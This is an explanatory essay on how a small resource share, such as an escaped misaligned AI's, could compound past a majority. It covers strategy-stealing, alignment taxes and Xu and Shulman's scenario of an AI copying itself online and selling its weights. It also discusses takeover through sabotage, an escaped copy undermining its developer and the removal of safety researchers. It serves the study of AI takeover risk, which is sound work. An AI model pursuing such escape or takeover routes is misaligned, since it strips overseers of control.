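# How fast a small share of resources can overtake a large one

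## The arithmetic of overtaking

In AI safety, overtaking by compounding means that an AI system starts with a very small share of the world's resources and ends up with most of them because its resources grow faster than everyone else's. The worry is usually about a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that conflict with what people want. Its resources could be computing power (the chips that run AI systems), money, factories or robots. Such a system might also gain resources by theft, deception or force, but growth alone could in principle be enough, and growth is the part that simple mathematics can describe.

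An unsigned online essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, explains why growth matters so much to the worry. Humanity starts with all the power, meaning flexible influence over the future. Suppose people mistakenly hand some of it to an AI system that will not give it back. Losing a tenth would be bad and losing half would be much worse, but people would still have the rest. To turn its share into nearly everything, the AI system has to grow its power faster than people grow theirs.

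The essay also includes an argument that this cannot happen. If an AI system holds 10% of the power, humanity can divide its own 90% into nine blocks of the same size and have each block copy whatever the AI system does. By symmetry, each block should do about as well as the AI system on average, so humanity keeps its 90%. This strategy-stealing argument can fail in at least two ways. People may not understand the AI system's strategy well enough to copy it, or they may understand it but be unable to carry it out. Either failure would leave a difference in growth rates, and the damage would depend on how large the difference is, how long it lasts and how small the AI system's share was at the start.

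### Share, ratio and parity

Call the party that starts with the tiny part the small holder, and everyone else taken together the majority. The small holder might be a misaligned AI system with 0.1% of the world's computing power. The majority would then be humans and the AI systems that work faithfully for them. The small holder's share, written s, is its part of the total. The ratio is its resources divided by the majority's:

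ratio = s / (1 − s)

A share of 10% is a ratio of 1 to 9, 1% is 1 to 99, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. At parity, the ratio is 1 and each side holds half. The share equals the ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

The ratio is the easier quantity to work with, because growth multiplies things. Suppose that the small holder's resources multiply by a every year and the majority's by b. These multipliers are growth factors, so growth of 5% a year is a factor of 1.05 and a yearly doubling is a factor of 2. After t years,

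ratio = (a / b)^t × starting ratio

Population geneticists have long used this formula to describe one type of organism replacing another. Qin (2026), in *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, writes it with the fitnesses of two competing types in place of a and b, and traces it to the geneticist Motoo Kimura's 1962 work. Qin points out that the formula assumes the fitnesses stay constant.

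The natural logarithm of a growth factor is its continuous growth rate, which is about 0.03 for growth of 3% a year and about 0.69 for a yearly doubling. The logarithm of the ratio of the small holder's resources to the majority's changes along a straight line, whose slope is the small holder's continuous growth rate minus the majority's. How fast the small holder gains ground therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates. A small holder that triples yearly while the majority doubles gains ground exactly as fast as one that grows 50% a year while the majority does not grow, because the ratio is multiplied by 1.5 each year in both cases.

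If the two rates are equal, the slope is zero and the ratio never changes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the US and British economies. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. The ratio also stays the same when something multiplies both sides equally, such as a fall in chip prices that doubles what everybody's money can buy.

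When the slope is constant but not zero, the share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) derives this for two competing populations. Because of this shape, anyone who watches the share instead of the ratio can miss how soon the small holder will overtake the large one. A holder that starts at 0.1% and whose ratio doubles every year has 3.1% after five years, which still looks negligible, although half of the time to parity has passed. It holds 11% after seven years, 34% after nine, just over 50% after ten and 99.9% after twenty.

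The strategy-stealing essay has a smaller example that starts at parity. An investor with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a rival firm, which triples its money every year while the investor only doubles the remaining $50. The ratio of the rival's money to the investor's grows by half each year. The rival has 60% of the combined money after one year, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Had it started with 0.1% of the money, it would have taken 17 years to reach parity at the same growth rates.

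### How many doublings it takes

A relative doubling is one doubling of the ratio, as opposed to a doubling of either side's absolute resources. The ratio has to rise from s / (1 − s) to 1, so the number of relative doublings to parity is

log2((1 − s) / s)

where log2 is the logarithm to base 2, the number of times one must double 1 to reach a given figure.

| Starting share | Majority's resources per unit held by the small holder | Relative doublings to parity |
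|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 13.3 |

Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds only about 3.3 relative doublings to the number needed to reach parity, since log2(10) is 3.32. The step from 10% to 1% adds slightly more, 3.5. A party with one millionth of the total needs about 20.

The time to parity depends less on the starting share, and more on the growth advantage, than most people would guess. Cutting the small holder's starting share from 0.1% to 0.01% makes the wait a third longer, while halving the yearly rate at which its ratio to the majority's share doubles makes the wait twice as long. A thousandfold lead therefore gives the majority little security if the small holder has a large and lasting growth advantage. Faster growth alone is also weak evidence that the small holder will win, because with a modest advantage the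 ten doublings it needs can take a very long time. A small holder that grows 5% a year against a majority that grows 3% needs about 360 years to get from 0.1% to parity.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks in an appendix whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its scenario, the company has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and has nine months left before competitors catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion after nine doublings, more than the rest of the world has.

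That calculation assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. The company starts with a share of about 0.25%, so it needs 8.6 relative doublings to draw level, and nine absolute doublings are enough if the rest of the world stands still. Suppose instead that the rest of the world's capital doubles once a year. This is roughly the speed that Forethought expects for physical capital once AI can do the full range of human cognitive work. After nine months, the rest of the world has about $673 trillion and the company is still behind. It draws level about two weeks later, at 9.4 months. The correction is small here because monthly doubling is so much faster than yearly doubling, but it becomes very large when the two speeds are close.

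### How large the yearly advantage must be

The yearly advantage is the small holder's growth factor divided by the majority's. Each year, the ratio of the small holder's resources to the majority's is multiplied by this number. To reach parity in T years, a small holder that starts with a share s of the total needs a yearly advantage equal to the T-th root of (1 − s)/s.

| Starting share | Parity in 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
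|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 32 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100 | 22 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

These figures are multiples of the majority's growth factor, not percentages. A small holder starting from 0.1% needs a yearly advantage of 4 to reach parity in five years. If the majority grows 5% a year, the small holder has to multiply its resources by about 4.2 each year, which is annual growth of roughly 320%. If the majority doubles every year, the small holder has to grow eightfold each year.

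To reach parity within a year, a party with a 0.1% share must grow by a factor of 999 relative to everyone else, which is hard to call compounding in any ordinary sense. A scenario in which a tiny AI system becomes dominant within months therefore needs either astonishing growth or some means other than growth. Over ten years, the required relative growth falls to a factor of about 2 per year from a 0.1% share, or 1.6 from 1%. Companies sometimes outgrow the economy around them by that much for a while, but to reach parity they would have to keep that advantage for the full ten years.

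Valaška and Boďová also treat the case in which the difference between the growth rates varies over time. The change in the logarithm of the ratio is then the sum of all the differences along the way. For yearly figures, this means multiplying the yearly advantages together. A small holder with 0.1% whose growth factor is ten times the majority's for one year, and equal to it afterwards, rises to just under 1% and stays there. A year of growing at half the majority's factor cancels a year of growing at twice that factor. An average taken over a short, unusually good period is therefore a poor guide to when the small holder will reach parity.

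The majority consists of multiple parties that grow at different rates. The faster ones make up a growing share of it, so its overall growth rate rises towards that of its fastest member, even if no member's own growth rate increases. The ratio formula still holds for any two individual parties. In Qin's treatment of models with many virus lineages, the ratio between any two lineages likewise depends only on the difference between their growth rates.

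Suppose the small holder has 0.1% and one company within the majority has 0.9% and grows just as fast. The company will always be nine times the size of the small holder, so the small holder's share can approach 10% as everyone else falls behind, but it can never exceed that. Even an imitator that started at the same size as the small holder would keep the small holder below half for good. This makes the strategy-stealing argument stronger than it first looks, since most of the majority can fail to copy the winning strategy without the small holder ever reaching half. But the share held by the rest of the majority still shrinks towards nothing. The imitator eventually holds almost everything the majority keeps, so the others need to be sure the imitator is on their side.

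These calculations assume that a party's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. The results change if it does, as in some models of an AI economy. They also change if a party grows by buying chips, because it can only buy as many as factories make.

### When the majority speeds up

Many researchers think that advanced AI could make the world economy grow much faster. Explosive growth usually means that gross world product (the world's total output) grows by more than 30% a year, a threshold that comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. The world economy would double every 2.6 years at 30% growth, compared with every 23 years at 3%, which is close to the pace of recent decades.

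Whether faster growth by the majority makes overtaking harder depends on what happens to the small holder's growth when the majority's growth rises. Overtaking can become harder because the target moves away more quickly, but it may not, because everything can also happen sooner.

**The small holder's own rate is fixed.** Suppose that the small holder doubles every six months whatever the majority does. This could happen if its growth depends on how fast its robots can build more robots and it has no access to the majority's inventions. The time to parity is the number of times the small holder must double relative to the majority, divided by the difference between the two sides' doublings per year. Starting from a 0.1% share, the small holder reaches parity in 5.1 years if the majority grows 3% a year. If the majority grows 30% a year, the threshold of explosive growth, parity takes 6.1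 years, only one year longer.

Beyond that, the delay grows quickly. Parity takes 10 years against a majority that doubles every year and 35 years against one that doubles every seven months. If the majority doubles every six months, parity never comes, and if it doubles faster still, the small holder's share shrinks. Cutting the majority's doubling time from seven months to six therefore delays parity more than all of its earlier acceleration combined.

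**The advantage is a fixed gap.** Here the ratio multiplies by the same number every year however fast the majority grows, so the date of parity does not change. Ordinary saving behaviour would produce this pattern. Suppose both sides earn the same return on their wealth, but the majority spends a tenth of its wealth every year while the small holder reinvests everything. The small holder's ratio then rises by 11% a year whatever the return, and it gets from 0.1% to parity in about 66 years.

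To maintain a fixed gap, the small holder must grow faster in absolute terms when the majority grows faster. For the ratio of its resources to the majority's to double every year, its resources have to multiply by 2.06 a year when the majority grows 3%, by 4 when the majority doubles, and by 20 when the majority grows tenfold. The overtaking date is the same in each case only because the small holder's growth increases along with the majority's.

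The same percentage-point lead in annual growth has less effect when both growth rates are higher. If the smaller holder's resources grow 13% a year and the larger holder's grow 3%, the ratio of smaller to larger is multiplied by about 1.10 each year. If they grow 110% and 100%, it is multiplied by only 1.05. Starting from a 0.1% share, the smaller holder takes about 75 years to reach parity in the slow economy and about 142 in the fast one. Applying a percentage-point lead from today's economy to an explosive one therefore overstates how fast the smaller holder would catch up.

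**The advantage is proportional.** The small holder completes p doublings for each doubling of the majority, with p above 1. An alignment tax, meaning the performance or growth the majority gives up to keep its AI systems aligned, could create this kind of advantage. If the tax cuts the majority's continuous growth rate by a fifth, and the small holder still grows at the full rate, then p is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

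Each time the majority doubles, the small holder gains p − 1 relative doublings. The number of majority doublings before parity is therefore

log2((1 − s) / s) / (p − 1)

Starting from 0.1% with p = 1.25, the minority reaches parity after about 40 doublings of the majority. With p = 1.1 it takes about 100 doublings, with p = 1.5 about 20, and with p = 2 about 10. Starting from 1% with p = 1.25, it takes about 27. The majority's growth rate doesn't affect these counts, but it determines how long each doubling takes, so if the majority doubles twice as fast and p stays the same, parity arrives in half the time.

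Biologists have often confused a proportional advantage with a fixed gap. Experimenters who grow a mutant strain alongside the original often report the mutant's fitness as its continuous growth rate divided by the original's, which is p. In *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, Chevin (2010) argues that the difference between the two rates, not their ratio, determines how fast the mutant takes over per unit of time. Two experiments can have the same difference, and so the same speed of replacement, while the ratio is much larger in the one whose original strain grows slowly.

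He does allow using the quotient if time is measured in generations of the original strain. For cells that divide in two, neglecting cell deaths, the gain per generation is ln 2 × (p − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.69. Leaving out the ln 2 overstates the strength of selection per generation by a factor of about 1.44. With p = 1.25, the correct figure is 0.17, so the ratio rises by about 19% with each doubling of the majority. The uncorrected figure of 0.25 would imply 28%.

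The table below gives the years to parity from a share of 0.1% under each assumption. The ratio doubles every year in the fixed-gap column.

| Growth of the majority | Small holder doubles every six months | Fixed gap | Proportional, p = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 5.1 | 10 | 935 |
| 30% a year | 6.1 | 10 | 105 |
| Doubles every year | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Doubles every seven months | 35 | 10 | 23 |
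| Doubles every six months | never | 10 | 20 |

Explosive growth makes overtaking harder for a small holder whose own growth rate is fixed. If the holder instead keeps a proportional advantage in growth rate, explosive growth makes overtaking no harder and brings parity sooner, after a couple of decades rather than many centuries in this example. Any argument that a fast-growing economy is safe from a small misaligned AI system, or especially exposed to one, depends on an assumption about how the system's growth responds to the economy's, and people often leave that assumption unstated.

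Which model is realistic depends a good deal on whether inventions spread. Forethought expects that, without a determined effort to prevent it, new technology would leak from the leaders to everyone else, as it did when Japan and China grew quickly by adopting methods developed elsewhere. If the majority speeds up because of inventions that the small holder can copy or buy, the small holder speeds up too, and a model that fixes its growth rate is wrong. Such a model is much more accurate if the majority can shut the small holder out of trade and new technology. Leaks from the small holder help the majority, which can then copy whatever gave the small holder its advantage.

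An advantage can also change form partway through. A small holder might keep p = 1.25 while the majority's doubling time falls from years to months, and then reach a physical limit on how fast anything can build copies of itself. Its growth rate is fixed from then on. If the majority reaches the same limit, the small holder loses its advantage and the ratio of their resources stops changing.

Overtaking through a proportional advantage also requires the economy to grow a great deal. Before the two holders are level, forty doublings multiply the majority's resources about a trillionfold, while the small holder's grow about a quadrillionfold. If the economy runs out of energy or materials before then, the small holder does not catch up, however quickly resources doubled.

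## An escaped AI compared with a rogue hedge-fund employee

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, ask how much influence an AI system could gain by escaping from its developer. In their story, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to train Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Alice uploads a copy of itself to the internet. In the naive version, the copy outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world because it has no alignment tax, the added expense or lost performance that comes from making an AI act as its developer intends.

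Xu and Shulman doubt this version. Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million times the escaped copy's resources, and they argue that the alignment tax would have to be very large for the copy to catch up. They compare the copy to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of its assets. Even if unethical business practices gave the employee a "2x higher yearly growth rate", catching up would take 13 years.

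### Two meanings of twice the growth rate

The 13 years come from log2(10,000), which is 13.3. The employee's money has to double relative to the fund's about once a year, so its yearly growth factor has to be twice the fund's. If the fund earns 5% a year, the employee has to multiply the money by 2.1 every year, a return of 110%, until both have about $1.9 trillion.

Most people would take "twice the growth rate" to mean that the employee earns 10% a year while the fund earns 5%. Hoagy, a commenter on the post, calculates 189 years for this case by dividing ln(10,000) by ln(1.05). This assumes that the ratio of the employee's money to the fund's rises by 5% a year. The ratio actually rises by 4.8% a year (1.10/1.05), so the exact answer is 198 years. (The figure of 189 is correct if the employee's continuous growth rate is twice the fund's, which means an annual return of 10.25%.) The correction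 is small compared with the gap between 13 years and 198.

If the fund earns an annual return g and the employee earns 2g, the ratio of the employee's money to the fund's is multiplied each year by (1 + 2g)/(1 + g). This factor is barely above 1 when returns are low, and it approaches 2, without reaching it, only when they are enormous.

| Fund's yearly return | Employee's yearly return | Years until the employee catches up |
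|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 198 |
| 10% | 20% | 106 |
| 25% | 50% | 51 |
| 50% | 100% | 32 |
| 100% | 200% | 23 |

These figures approach a limit of thirteen years as returns go to infinity. An employee who earns double the fund's return always takes longer than that to overtake the fund.

Overtaking the world takes longer than overtaking the fund, but it requires fewer extra doublings than one might expect. If the employee multiplies the money by 2.1 every year, and the world's capital starts at $400 trillion, as in Forethought's scenario, and grows 3% a year, the employee passes the fund after 13 years and the rest of the world after 21. No real trader could do this, because a strategy that earns 110% on $100 million runs out of profitable trades long before the trader has trillions to invest.

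Hoagy also separates growth through returns on existing capital from growth through new capital that other people hand over. Growth through new capital can easily be faster than a doubling every year. Hoagy gives the example of the asset manager BlackRock, since large passive funds came to manage trillions of dollars with fairly small price advantages and no better strategy. An AI system might attract customers' money or computing power in a similar way. But managed money is only partly the manager's own resource, since clients can usually withdraw it once they stop trusting the manager.

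### How large the alignment tax has to be

Xu and Shulman claim that the tax "would have to be very large", but they don't say whether they mean a one-time tax on the majority or one that permanently slows its growth. Their claim is right for a one-time tax, but only sometimes right for one that permanently slows growth.

Suppose the majority gives up half of everything it owns to make its AI systems safe, and afterwards grows as fast as the escaped AI. If the escaped AI started with 0.1% of resources, it now has to double nine times relative to the majority to catch up, instead of ten. But because both grow at the same rate, it never closes the remaining gap. A one-off tax like this closes a thousandfold gap by itself only if it takes 99.9% of what the majority owns. A delay has the same effect as a one-off tax, so standing still while the escaped AI doubles once sets the majority back as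 much as giving up half of what it owns.

A permanent tax on the majority gives the small holder a proportional advantage. If the tax cuts the majority's continuous growth rate by a fraction c, then p is 1/(1 − c), and the majority doubles (1 − c)/c times for each relative doubling the small holder needs to reach parity. The table shows the results for both ends of Xu and Shulman's range and for a starting share of 0.1%.

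| Permanent cut in the majority's growth rate | Majority 100 times larger | Small holder starts with 0.1% | Majority a million times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 658 | 986 | 1,973 |
| 5% | 126 | 189 | 379 |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 179 |
| 20% | 27 | 40 | 80 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 20 |

With a 10% cut and a starting share of 0.1%, parity comes only after about 90 doublings of the majority's resources. That takes roughly 2,100 years if the majority grows 3% a year and 90 years if it doubles every year. Ninety doublings would also multiply the majority's resources by about 10^27, which no economy confined to the Earth could manage. With a 50% cut, parity takes only ten doublings. The majority's economy then grows about a thousandfold, which many people who expect explosive growth would consider possible.

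Rearranging the formula gives the tax that a small holder needs to catch up within a given amount of growth. A holder starting with 0.1% needs the majority's growth rate to be 50% lower than its own if the majority has ten doublings left before growth ends, a third lower if it has twenty, and 9% lower if it has a hundred. So Xu and Shulman are right that the tax must be very large for a takeover within a few doublings, but a moderate tax would be enough over a long period of growth.

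Xu and Shulman are concerned with a "substantial fraction" of the world's resources, which could be less than half. If safety measures halve the majority's growth rate, the small holder gets from 0.1% to a tenth of the total in about seven majority doublings, compared with about ten to reach half. But a large slowdown may be temporary. If the majority grows at half speed for three of its own doublings and then finds a way to stay safe without growing more slowly, the small holder's share rises from 0.1% to 0.8% and stops there.

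### What the escaped copy takes with it

Xu and Shulman also argue that the starting gap is much smaller than it looks. A hedge fund's value comes partly from its money and partly from trading strategies that beat the market. An employee who knows the strategies takes some of that value when they leave, and could sell the knowledge to other funds. Counting this knowledge, they think the employee's share of the fund's wealth is perhaps closer to 10% than to 0.01%.

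With the same growth advantage, an employee can catch a fund ten times larger in a quarter of the time needed to catch one 10,000 times larger, because the logarithm of 10 is a quarter of the logarithm of 10,000. An employee whose growth factor is twice the fund's needs 3.3 years instead of 13.3, and one who earns 10% against the fund's 5% needs 49.5 years instead of 198. But knowing the fund's strategies only lets the employee match the fund's growth rate, so an employee who starts with a tenth of the fund's resources will always have a tenth.

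Alice's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run Alice. Xu and Shulman imagine that Alice offers its weights to Beta, a competitor of Alpha, and estimate what Beta would pay. They assume that a monopoly on Alice-level models is worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion, or one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition between the two companies halves the profits, and that Beta captures 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from their assumptions, but the upper one should be $750 billion, because competition reduces the $3 trillion to $1.5 trillion and Beta gets at most half of that.

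The price could also be much lower. Ben Pace, another commenter, points out that two competitors can cut profits by far more than half, since each can undercut the other until prices reach the cost of production. Xu replied that in theory perfect competition would push the price down to the cost of supplying one more unit, which is very low for software, but that he was unsure what happens in practice and had looked for data without success.

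The rest of the world has $400 trillion of capital. If Alice sold itself for $50 billion, its share would be about 0.01%, and if it sold itself for $750 billion, about 0.2%. To reach parity, its capital would then have to double relative to the rest of the world's between 9 and 13 times.

Xu and Shulman's larger claim is that if AI systems produced most economic output, the market for models like Alice would be a large part of the world economy, and the weights would be worth a small to moderate fraction of the world's wealth. They expect this because investors would see AGI coming. They quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much six months earlier to train an AI that could merely transform the world. They think that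 under such competition, training a powerful model might return three times the investment, but not thirty. The cost of training would rise towards the value of the model, and both would be huge. They accept that the argument is weaker for less powerful systems, whose value depends on whether investors can overcome their uncertainty and pay for expensive training in advance.

This makes it conceivable that Alice could start with 1% or even 10% of the world's wealth. But the value of a set of weights doesn't compound by itself, and it falls when a better model appears, so Alice has to turn it into something that grows, such as factories or chips, while buyers are still interested. The sale also strengthens Beta. If Beta's copy of Alice works faithfully for Beta, then Beta, which is part of the majority, grows faster too, and the sale may do little to increase Alice's wealth relative to the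 majority's after the initial payment. If the copy secretly works for the escaped Alice, the sale is worth far more to Alice than its price.

### Whether resources are a single quantity

Some of the post's readers rejected the comparison of resources altogether. Donald Hobson argues in a comment that it assumes an agent's resources are a well-defined amount, that they grow only slowly, through reinvestment, and that weaker agents cannot sabotage them. He considers this plainly false. He says that money can nominally belong to one party while benefiting another, and that the first party to build self-replicating nanotechnology might win everything, perhaps needing only insight and common laboratory equipment. He adds that nuclear weapons are no help to an army if an AI system can write a message that makes the commanders aim them where it wants.

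Daniel Kokotajlo agrees with Hobson and offers historical cases. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes how small forces under Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered empires in the Americas, and how a small Portuguese force under Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean. He thinks three such conquerors from one small region in a single generation are too many to attribute to luck. He also warns that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and his overall opinion had not changed.

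The objection is correct that a party with more dollars or chips may lose a conflict to one with fewer. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any single measure of competitiveness exists, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. The setting can matter too, as a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

But the arithmetic of compounding can still describe any single resource that people can count, with sudden gains treated as jumps in the ratio. Sabotage that destroys half of the majority's resources has the same effect as one relative doubling. To replace all ten of the doublings that a holder with 0.1% needs, an attack has to destroy 99.9% of the majority's resources or capture about half of everything. Hobson's examples are attacks on that scale. Cortés's conquest also involved a jump, because most of the soldiers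 who fought for him were local allies he had recruited. The growth calculation shows how long overtaking would take without such a jump. Anyone who expects a much faster takeover is assuming a jump and should say what it would be.

In his comment on the post, Kokotajlo also questions whether the majority can always pay the alignment tax. The copy of Alice still inside Alpha may refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans, and perhaps no amount of money could make it work wholeheartedly for Alpha. The tax would then be close to 100% of the growth that Alpha could get from its best AI, and the escaped copy, starting from a 0.1% share, would need little more than its own ten doublings to overtake. He adds that the escaped copy could deliberately increase the tax, for example by removing important safety researchers.

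### Why the majority might keep up

The hedge-fund example assumes that the rogue party grows faster. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) explains why it might not. In its example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans keep their 99% by dividing into 99 groups that each do as well as the AI by copying its strategy.

This argument needs what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and put the profits in a different bank account. Some other strategies are less useful to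 a minority. For example, a majority can copy a minority's strategy of working only with agents who share its values, but a minority gains much less by copying this strategy from a majority.

The mathematics comes from Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each player chooses an action and receives part of a fixed total, and the rules treat all players alike. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows the other players' strategy. The coalition can then secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average. The proof splits the coalition into k − 1 groups, each as large as the group of other players, and has each choose its actions with the same probabilities as the other players. By symmetry, each group does as well on average as the other players, so the other players cannot expect more than 1/k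 of the total. With k = 100, this gives the 99 groups in Christiano's argument.

The theorem guarantees only an average outcome, which matters if the winner takes everything. Each of a hundred equal parties might have a 1% chance of ending up with the whole world, so the humans would face a 1% chance of losing everything instead of a certain loss of 1%. A comment on Taylor's post shows that no stronger guarantee is possible, since in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total.

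Taylor also sees a difficulty in applying the theorem to the real world. Players in her model can choose the same action wherever they are, but the best way to gain resources in practice depends on circumstances such as location. The majority must therefore copy how its opponent turns circumstances into a plan, and she does not think it is obvious how to do that. Christiano himself concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail. He adds that a majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it.

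### How the unaligned side could still grow faster

Some of the failures on Christiano's list have little to do with growth. For instance, a group with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it receives half. If the threat worked, the group would reach parity immediately. Other failures would make the two sides grow at different rates.

Christiano considers alignment itself the most important of them. If people can build very capable AI systems but cannot make them pursue human goals, then building one is an excellent way to advance whatever goals the AI happens to have, but it doesn't help people achieve theirs. People can see exactly what the unaligned side is doing and still be unable to use the same strategy for their own goals.

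The less skilled the majority is, the more it needs to know about a strategy to use it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that learns its rival trains a large machine-learning model on market data. The fund can't use this information without good engineers, unless it also has the rival's source code and data. A very competent fund might need only the instruction to make as much money as possible. According to the essay, research on how AI systems work internally is one way for people to learn strategies in enough detail to use them.

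The majority loses less ground if it copies an unaligned AI's methods late than if it can never copy them. Suppose that an AI with 1% of resources finds a method that doubles its annual growth factor relative to everyone else's, and that the majority takes two years to adopt it. The ratio of the AI's resources to the majority's rises fourfold, and the AI's share reaches 3.9% and stays there. To keep gaining, the AI has to find new methods at least as fast as the majority adopts the old ones. That seems quite possible if the AI is better at research than any system the majority has, and much less likely if the majority has aligned systems of equal ability.

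The majority may also fail to organise itself. Unaligned AI systems might have goals that are easier to state precisely, which could help them agree on a compromise and act as one efficient coalition. Humans who haven't yet decided what they want may find it harder to form 99 equally efficient coalitions. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a large problem, because people have reasonable ways to share control, such as voting on how to use jointly owned resources or even holding lotteries that concentrate influence in a few hands.

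The resources that AI companies devote to safety are the alignment tax discussed earlier. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, gives some idea of how large a tax people in the field find plausible. One company in the story raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9% after its AI causes several deaths. Later, the leading American company devotes 20% to alignment and control. If the majority's growth rate fell by 4%, 9% or 20%, a small holder starting from 0.1% would reach parity after the majority had doubled about 240, 100 or 40 times, respectively.

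These percentages leave out slowdowns that don't appear in a safety budget. Another company in the scenario makes its AI reason in ordinary text so that researchers can monitor it. Reasoning in text is less efficient, so the company falls further behind its main rival despite having more computing power. The misaligned AI is also slowed by an alignment problem, because it works to make its successors share its goals. Only the difference between the two sides' slowdowns changes the ratio, so if both lose 10% of their growth rate to keep their systems loyal, neither gains on the other.

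Carlsmith distinguishes the disadvantage of having to make an AI pursue the intended goals from disadvantages that come from the goals themselves. Rules against lying, cheating and stealing could slow down the people who follow them even if alignment itself put them at no disadvantage. Christiano also raises this, and notes that an unscrupulous agent could get ahead unless the majority agrees to crush such agents. He suspects the effect is small, because most of what people care about in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he isn't confident.

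People also spend resources on things other than growth. In Christiano's example, the AI devotes its whole 1% of resources to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI therefore gets about 9.2% of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority could recover the lost influence, for example by taxing savers.

Whether it happens only once depends on who saves. If a tenth of human wealth belongs to people who reinvest everything, that part grows as fast as the AI's wealth and remains 9.9 times its size. The AI's share then approaches but never exceeds 9.2%, as Christiano's figure implies. If instead everybody consumes nine tenths of their income each year, no part of the majority keeps pace and the AI's advantage compounds. With returns of 5% a year, the majority's wealth grows 0.5% a year and the AI goes from 1% to parity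 in 105 years. With returns of 100%, the majority's wealth grows 10% a year while the AI's doubles, and parity takes less than eight years. A majority that keeps consuming the same part of its income is therefore in much more danger in a fast-growing economy. A permanent tax on the AI's wealth could cancel the difference if the authorities can find that wealth.

Values can also favour growth directly. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips gathers resources to make paperclips eventually, so it has a reason not to waste them. A locust-like agent might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Two parties that both want to use resources can agree not to race so wastefully, since both would gain, but a locust-like agent has no reason to agree because it wants to burn the resources.

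A 1% advantage in exponential growth is very small. With p = 1.01, a holder that starts with 0.1% of resources needs about a thousand doublings of the majority's resources to reach parity. In a race for galaxies, however, being slightly faster could be decisive if whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it. Carlsmith says that the outcome depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he is not an expert, and he is wary of people who feel sure that defenders would have the advantage. One commenter on the talk puts the probability of a defenders' advantage at perhaps 80%, and so estimates that leaving locust-like agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

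Carlsmith admits that his choice of opponent is a little unfair, since he can pick whichever of all possible values compete best against good ones, and real competition may never produce an agent with those values. A milder version of his worry doesn't need such an extreme agent. Parties that value power or growth a little more for its own sake reinvest a little more, and over many doublings their share of the total grows. This happens within the majority as well as between the majority and a misaligned AI. Carlsmith's remedy is to restrict some kinds of competition, which might mean banning the creation of locust-like agents or limiting how fast anyone may expand. He finds this frightening too, because whoever enforced the limits would need a lot of control over everyone else.

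## Laboratory bacteria and coronavirus variants

The hedge-fund employee and the escaped AI are imaginary, but biologists have watched rare types overtake common ones many times. Two of the best records come from a long-running laboratory experiment with bacteria and from the virus that causes COVID-19. Bacteria and viruses can't plan, bargain or form alliances, so these cases come close to testing growth alone.

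### Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) follows twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each in its own flask. Every day, researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh liquid and discard nearly all of the rest. The bacteria then multiply about a hundredfold before their glucose runs out, which takes log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings a day. According to *Return of the coli*, a post on the experiment's website, the researchers restarted the count at 82,000 generations when the experiment returned to Michigan State University in September 2025.

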